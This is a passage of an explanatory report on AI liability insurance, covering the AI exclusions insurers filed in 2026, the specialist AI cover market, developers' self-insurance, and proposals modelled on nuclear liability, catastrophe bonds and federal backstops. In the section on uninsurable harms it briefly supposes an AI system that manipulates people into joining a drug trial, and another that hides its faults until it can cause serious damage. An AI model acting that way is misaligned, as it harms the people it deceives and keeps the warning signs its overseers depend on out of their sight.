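The verdict on average loss is the least secure of the three. Jia and colleagues also wrote that there is little historical data from which to estimate an average, so the study shows that the figure is unknown, not that it is too high. CSIS tried to illustrate the range of losses with real cases, from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, through a deepfake fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It presented them as one kind of failure, AI confidently producing false content, but an insurer would price bad advice, fraud and copyright separately.

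Information asymmetry matters more for AI than it did for nanomaterials. A business knows which model it uses, for what purpose, and whether a person checks the results, but its insurer often doesn't. Insurers could reduce that gap by requiring audits, outside certification or incident reports, as Jia and colleagues suggested. Some of the risk would still be unknown to both sides, because even the developer cannot fully explain why a model produces a given answer.

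### What underwriters know about their customers' AI

A mid-2025 survey of 144 market participants by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, suggests that insurers have not yet collected basic information about AI risk. According to CSIS, the association cautioned that most answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data". It described insurers as remote from their customers' use of AI and said underwriters collected little data on it.

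As with nanomaterials, underwriters who do not ask customers about their use of AI cannot charge the careful ones less. Lloyd's lacked data despite concern about AI there. CSIS reports that boards at Lloyd's ranked AI as their second-biggest risk, after geopolitics, and that 86 per cent of underwriters expected their customers to use more of it over the next two to three years.

### Exclusions on file and exclusions in use

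In the United States, an insurer that wants to change its standard wording usually has to file the new text with state regulators. If they approve it, the insurer may attach it to policies, typically when a customer renews. Most of the alarming figures about AI exclusions describe filings and approvals, not the number of policies that contain an exclusion.

The standard exclusions took effect in January 2026. They come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. One of the exclusions, form CG4047, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons explains that it defines generative AI broadly, as a learning system or model trained on data that can create content or responses, including computer code. The form is optional, so an insurer can choose which customers' policies to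 attach it to.

W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, proposed a harsher exclusion, which would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products or services that incorporate it. CSIS pointed out that the exclusion would apply even if a claimant only alleged that AI was involved. If a heater with an AI thermostat caused a fire, the insurer might refuse to pay even if the thermostat had worked perfectly. The wording is as broad as Continental Western's 2008 exclusion of nanotechnology.

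In April 2026, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. CSIS counted more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for such exclusions in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. AIG also filed, but said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. CSIS wrote that people generally agree existing blanket policies cover AI, and that exclusions could become the norm at the next round of renewals.

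CSIS also used a table of 14 AI risks against eight types of policy to show insurers' retreat, and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. However, the table is adapted from a 2023 Aon analysis, so it predates the exclusions of 2026. Many of the gaps are also normal, since employment insurance, for example, would not be expected to cover patent infringement. The table is better evidence that AI risks cut across the usual types of policy than that insurers were withdrawing.

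CSIS calls the result regulation "by withdrawal" and fears that it will slow the adoption of AI. A business that loses its cover has a reason to take more care, because it now bears its own losses, and it may drop a risky use altogether. But a general exclusion applies equally to well-tested and reckless systems, so it doesn't help the business tell them apart. If the business keeps using AI and cannot pay damages, the people it injures bear the loss.

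### The specialist market

A few insurers have instead chosen to offer explicit cover for AI. Munich Re, another large reinsurer, sells a product called aiSure to companies that provide or use AI. Munich Re's experts examine the system first, and the price depends on the model's error rate. Armilla, an agency backed by insurers at Lloyd's, covers legal costs and damages when a model underperforms, including when its output contains made-up facts. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. Underwriters at Beazley now ask how a customer controls AI as a condition of cover.

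These products come closer to regulation by insurance than LexNanoShield did for nanomaterials, because basing premiums on error rates rewards a company for reducing errors. But an error rate mainly measures the routine mistakes of one system. It may be of little use for estimating the risk of deliberate misuse or of a rare defect that thousands of customers share.

The terms are also narrow. The insurer AXA XL has extended its cyber policies to cover contaminated training data, some infringements of usage rights and liability under the EU's AI Act. The extension applies mainly to companies that develop and run their own models, and Jia and colleagues noted that it may not cover users of services such as ChatGPT. According to CSIS, limits in the specialist market reach only $25–50 million per customer. That could be enough for a small firm's chatbot, but it is far too little for a company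 whose model is used by thousands of other businesses.

Cyber insurance is the precedent insurers cite most often. The first policies, in the late 1990s, were narrow and had very low limits, and the market took about twenty years to mature. CSIS gives two different accounts of how it affected security. In one, insurers' requirements determined how companies practiced cybersecurity. In the other, the market matured even though insurers had no way to verify customers' security well enough to discipline them. Both may be partly true, since an insurer's questionnaire can spread a security practice without proving that customers follow it.

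### How the developers insure themselves

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have much larger potential liabilities than most of their customers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged by Aon. The figure is disputed, but even $300 million would be only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Kalinich said that the industry does not yet have enough capacity (capital that insurers and reinsurers commit to a risk) for model providers.

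CSIS wrote that Anthropic was paying the settlement from its own balance sheet. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not cover the full amount, which leaves open whether insurers contributed. Anthropic has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements.

Another option is a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored one, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive sets money aside for losses, but unless it also buys reinsurance, no outsider shares those losses or has a financial reason to inspect the developer's safety work. The developer still has an incentive to avoid losses, but only up to the value of its assets.

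Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees paid in the previous twelve months. A company that had paid $200,000 could recover no more than that, even if a faulty answer cost it $5 million. The main exception is intellectual property, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect customers against claims. Liability for injury, discrimination or defamation mostly stays with the customer, whose insurer may soon exclude it. This weakens any safety incentive from insurance, because the customer can choose how to use a model but only the developer can change how it was trained.

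Anthropic expressed doubts about insurance in the IPO prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the prospectus as saying that the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". The filing adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

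Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it does show that a leading developer is not counting on insurance to pay for one.

### Lawsuits and confirmed losses

Businesses have become much more worried about AI. In Allianz Commercial's annual survey (2026), it rose from tenth to second among global business risks, behind cyber incidents, and 32 per cent of respondents named it. But in July 2026, Allianz's *AI Risk* reported that the number of clearly confirmed AI losses remained limited. Judged by claims alone, AI would not be among the most important causes of loss.

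Lawsuits over AI are rising fast in America. CSIS cites a count by Testudo, which sells AI insurance, that shows the cumulative number of lawsuits involving generative AI growing by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is so large partly because the starting year, 2021, was before ChatGPT existed, and because a cumulative total can never fall. Wolfe Research separately estimates that about 800 consumer lawsuits related to AI were filed against American businesses in 2025, up 140 per cent in a year. Some of these cases will fail or settle cheaply, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of what insurers will pay.

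Confirmed losses may also understate the losses that AI contributes to. Allianz described a large "grey area" where AI probably contributed to a loss but nobody can prove it, such as a fraudulent email that a criminal may have written with a chatbot. Insurers would record that loss as ordinary cybercrime. Tracing a loss to an AI model may be harder than tracing an engineered particle to its maker, especially when the model only made an old kind of fraud more convincing.

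Allianz expects losses to increase substantially because errors are normal in AI systems, even well-designed and properly installed ones. A system that makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 decisions will make 100 a day if it makes a million decisions a day. Insurers can price such mistakes once they have enough claims, but they have much less evidence for pricing a defect that affects every user of a model at once.

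## Proposals to govern frontier AI through liability and insurance

### How a premium could make a developer more careful

Most proposals to govern frontier AI through insurance start with the developer, because its customers cannot change how a model was trained. A liability rule makes the developer pay for harm its models cause, but that cost may arrive years later or never, so a developer in a hurry can easily ignore it. Insurance turns the cost into a premium that the developer has to pay now and the insurer can raise if the developer is careless.

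Liability alone gives a company less reason to take precautions if it is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay for all the damage it might cause. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets, and its model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $40 million a year would halve that chance. The expected damage would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million, so society gains if the developer buys the safeguard. But the developer can lose at most its $2 billion, so its own expected loss would fall only from $20 million a year to $10 million, a saving smaller than the safeguard's cost. In general, a precaution that costs *c* and lowers the probability of a harm *H* by Δ*p* benefits society if *c* < Δ*p* × *H*, but it benefits a developer with assets *A* only if *c* < Δ*p* × min(*H*, *A*).

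Now suppose the law requires the developer to insure against the full $20 billion. If the insurer charges the expected loss, the safeguard cuts the premium from $200 million to $100 million, so the developer buys the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard exists and works. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and compulsory insurance makes the developer less careful by removing even the $10 million incentive it had before.

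The premium also depends on what the developer is liable for. Under American negligence law, an injured person must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts apply this test too narrowly. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A developer that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards could fail. Weil would instead apply strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. The law already applies it to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

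### The nuclear model

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) bases its proposal on the rules for nuclear power. AI developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. This liability would be exclusive, meaning that victims could sue only the developer and not the businesses that use its model, so one accident would lead to claims on the developer's insurance rather than on thousands of policies. The liability would also be capped. Trout thought that a cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to do less business rather than take more care.

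Developers would have to carry insurance for this liability. One of Trout's reasons was that a developer could be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages it owed. Another was the winner's curse, in which the company that gets ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. A premium set by an outside insurer might correct that company's optimism.

The American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which arranges cover for nuclear accidents in layers. The operator's own insurance pays about the first $500 million, and the country's nuclear operators together pay roughly the next $13 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government as the layer above. But the Act caps liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains, and Congress decides what further compensation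 to provide. A $50 billion accident would therefore leave about $36.5 billion for Congress or the victims to cover.

Sharing the cost gives operators a reason to watch one another. Many also belong to a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) that requires members to join the industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout recounts that when a utility once ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives were dismissed as a result. This is a much clearer case of insurance reinforcing safety than anything in the history of nanomaterials. However, federal regulators were inspecting the same plants, so insurers deserve only part of the credit.

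The comparison with AI fails in several places. The United States has dozens of nuclear reactors but only a handful of frontier AI developers. If five developers shared a $13 billion layer, each would owe $2.6 billion, and they might have to raise it just as the accident was driving investors away. A release of radiation is also easier to define than an AI accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what would count as an insurable "AI incident".

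Weil objects to the cap itself, which he thinks makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. He thinks it was tolerable for nuclear power only because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody yet has equivalent rules for frontier AI. Trout replies that a company's assets limit its liability anyway, so a cap set well above them, with compulsory insurance, is better than no cap. This is convincing to the extent that insurers can supply the cover.

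### Harms that no insurer could pay for

Some imaginable harms would exceed any company's assets and the limits of any insurance policy, so Weil proposes making developers pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to recruit volunteers and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. The developer would compensate them and also pay punitive damages for the larger catastrophe that a similar system might have caused.

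Weil calculates that if 1,000 such warnings occur for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten warnings per catastrophe, the limit falls to ten times that loss. No one knows the ratio for AI, and a system that hid its faults until it could do serious damage might give no warning.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubted that courts could estimate such risks consistently, and suspected that developers would see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. He proposed a compulsory government scheme that charges developers a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts about how likely various disasters are. To encourage honesty, experts would earn more for answers that prove more common than respondents had predicted. The fees would help to fund safety research.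 Under the nuclear scheme, the government set a plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely. Trout wanted to avoid this weakness. His scheme would reward safety if the experts' estimates were reasonably accurate, but he acknowledged that the survey method needs more testing.

### Loss prevention against moral hazard

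*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighed insurers' loss prevention against moral hazard. Loss prevention can outweigh moral hazard only where policyholders were taking too little care to begin with.

Judgment-proofness is the textbook explanation for why companies take too little care, and Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can help. He was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness was not the main problem in frontier AI. He estimated that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, and asked which developers could pay a claim of that size themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta clearly could. He was less sure about OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, and Anthropic, valued at about $60 billion.

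Those figures are out of date. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its stock market listing in November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day's trading. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web, so it might still need its investors' help to pay a $20 billion claim. The new figures mostly strengthen Trout's conclusion, but only for claims of that size. Trout later cited an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. No developer could pay for a loss on that scale, and commercial insurance would barely reduce the shortfall.

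Trout gave other reasons why developers take too little care. They are racing for market share, and their competitors benefit from any safety research they pay for. An accident at one company could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but each company would rather let the others pay to prevent one. Young companies also tend to be overconfident.

He warned against a broad requirement to carry cover, such as $100 million, for AI harms of all kinds, because insurers would compete on price and exclude catastrophes, and the largest companies would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves. He preferred a narrow rule under which a few frontier developers must carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that they do not individually own. Conversations with insurers suggested that the market would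 not supply more than about $500 million, so developers would need to form a mutual insurer. Failing that, the government could force insurers to cover them jointly.

A mutual would have access to its members' engineers and could pay for research that benefits them all. Trout notes that most of the well-known successes of regulation by insurance involve mutuals. But a mutual with five members cannot rely on the law of large numbers, and if overconfidence is common across the industry, the members may set their own premiums too low. Trout's requirement for a high financial-strength rating is only a partial safeguard, because the rating agency would also have to judge a risk that nobody has measured.

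### The objection from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to help developers limit their liability without making AI much safer. Their evidence comes from more than two decades of cyber insurance. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, so insurers lacked figures on how often attacks happened and what they cost. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums.

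Insurers also struggled to judge their customers' security. They relied on long questionnaires, which could establish that a company used encryption but not that the encryption was set up properly. Insurers that inspected more thoroughly risked losing customers to competitors. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often saved nothing on its premium, as in the earlier example where the insurer cannot see the safeguard.

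Insurers didn't know which precautions worked best either, partly because of the lawyers they supplied after an attack. These lawyers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which defences had been in place, in case the information helped someone sue. That protected the policyholder and the insurer from claims, but it made the next attack harder to prevent.

Trout (2026) replied in January with *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. By then he was a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up that stands to gain if the market grows. He had finished the research before joining, and the company did not fund it. He pointed out that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require controls such as a second form of identification at login. AI is also cheaper to test than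 a nuclear reactor, because experts can attack a live system and see how it fails. He argued that insurers can price rare disasters when they know they are covering them. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years.

Trout also argues that crude prices can still help. If the premium rises with the scale of a developer's business, the developer has a reason to deploy less, even if deploying more safely would not lower the premium. That would slow a race, but it would penalise careful and careless developers alike. He cites the profitability of cyber insurance as evidence that aggregate pricing works, but an insurer can stay profitable by raising premiums after a bad year, so its profits do not show that its customers suffer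 fewer attacks.

The two sides partly agree. Trout accepts that only policy, such as disclosure rules and clearer liability, can stop insurers from investing in lawyers instead of safety. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may manage some AI risks well, such as crashes of driverless cars, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count. They disagree most about rare catastrophes, where Trout sees the greatest opportunity and evidence is scarcest.

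### Data, bonds and backstops

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a way to build the market Trout wants. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) lists it among its publications, but Trout is the lead author, and his 36 co-authors include people from insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The plan has eight parts: incident data, research on accumulation, safety standards, policy wording, customer selection, pricing, monitoring and claims handling. Trout and his colleagues believe these could together make cover in the billions of dollars available by 2030.

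They propose that insurers deal with missing loss data by relying less on past losses. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so past claims soon become a poor guide to new systems. Insurers would use test results to set premiums and could require a technical investigation before settling a major claim, which would also address the problem with lawyers. Their advice on accumulation is more defensive. Insurers should study it but, for now, exclude losses caused by the failure of an underlying model, which would protect insurers but leave their customers exposed to those losses.

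CSIS proposes starting with an incident database at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously, as pilots report near misses, but would have to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff also want data collection to be compulsory, which makes this the least disputed of the proposals. CSIS also proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify how companies control their AI, so that insurers need not rely on questionnaires.

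Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes a scheme in which investors would put money into a fund and receive a yearly payment from developers. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards compensation. Safer developers, as measured by an independent index, would pay less.

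The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 per cent a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors, so developers would pay 10–14 per cent of the fund each year. Five developers paying $10 million each could support a fund of $350–500 million, which would cover at most half a per cent of a $100 billion catastrophe. Safer developers would pay less only if the index measured safety well, and building such an index raises the same problems that insurers already face. A catastrophe that caused investors to lose money in the fund might also reduce the value of their technology shares.

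Government exercises could at least estimate the size of potential losses. Every year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and requires most insurers that sell terrorism cover to estimate what they would pay. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes and note that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4–7 million a year to run. Adding up the estimates would show how losses could build up across insurers, which no single insurer can see. But the exercise would not estimate the probability of a disaster, which insurers also need to set a premium.

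For the largest losses, CSIS recommends a federal backstop modelled on Price-Anderson. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay above that. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme now but wait for loss data before setting its terms. The law would also have to define in advance which catastrophes qualify. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether a $1.4 billion loss counted as an act of war.

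| Proposal | Missing loss data | Accumulation | Harms too large to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual | Draws on members' expertise | Concentrates it in one specialised insurer | Pays a small part |
| Eight-part plan | Pools incidents and uses test results | Studies it, but excludes failures of underlying models for now | Leaves them to mutuals, bonds and governments |
| Incident database | Supplies the data directly | May reveal shared causes | Pays nothing |
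| Licensed verifiers | Supply evidence about precautions | Do little | Pay nothing |
| Catastrophe bonds | Need a risk index first | Move some losses to investors | Pay up to $500 million at first |
| Loss-estimation exercise | Estimates size, not probability | Adds up losses across insurers | Pays nothing |
| Federal backstop | Needs the data first | Absorbs the largest shared losses | Pays above the industry's share |

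The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow, as one did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that a government backstop would cost nothing if they are right, because it would never pay out. But a promise of public money can weaken the incentive to take care even if no disaster follows. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism insurance scheme, which they regard as a subsidy, has had this effect.

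### The law in December 2026

Legislators have so far focused more on disclosure than liability. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report the risks of their models and the safeguards they use. It caps penalties under the act at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, but victims can still sue under ordinary law. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed a year earlier, would have clarified developers' liability for certain catastrophes. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

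The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

The European Commission in 2025 withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for claimants to prove that an AI system had caused their injury. But the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable if a defect injures someone. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not the purely financial losses of a business. CSIS doubts that it will change much in practice before the end of the decade.

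Neither SB 53 nor the revised directive requires a developer to buy liability insurance, and the 2026 proposals still treat compulsory cover as an option for governments to consider. By contrast, Massachusetts has required car owners to carry liability insurance since 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed.
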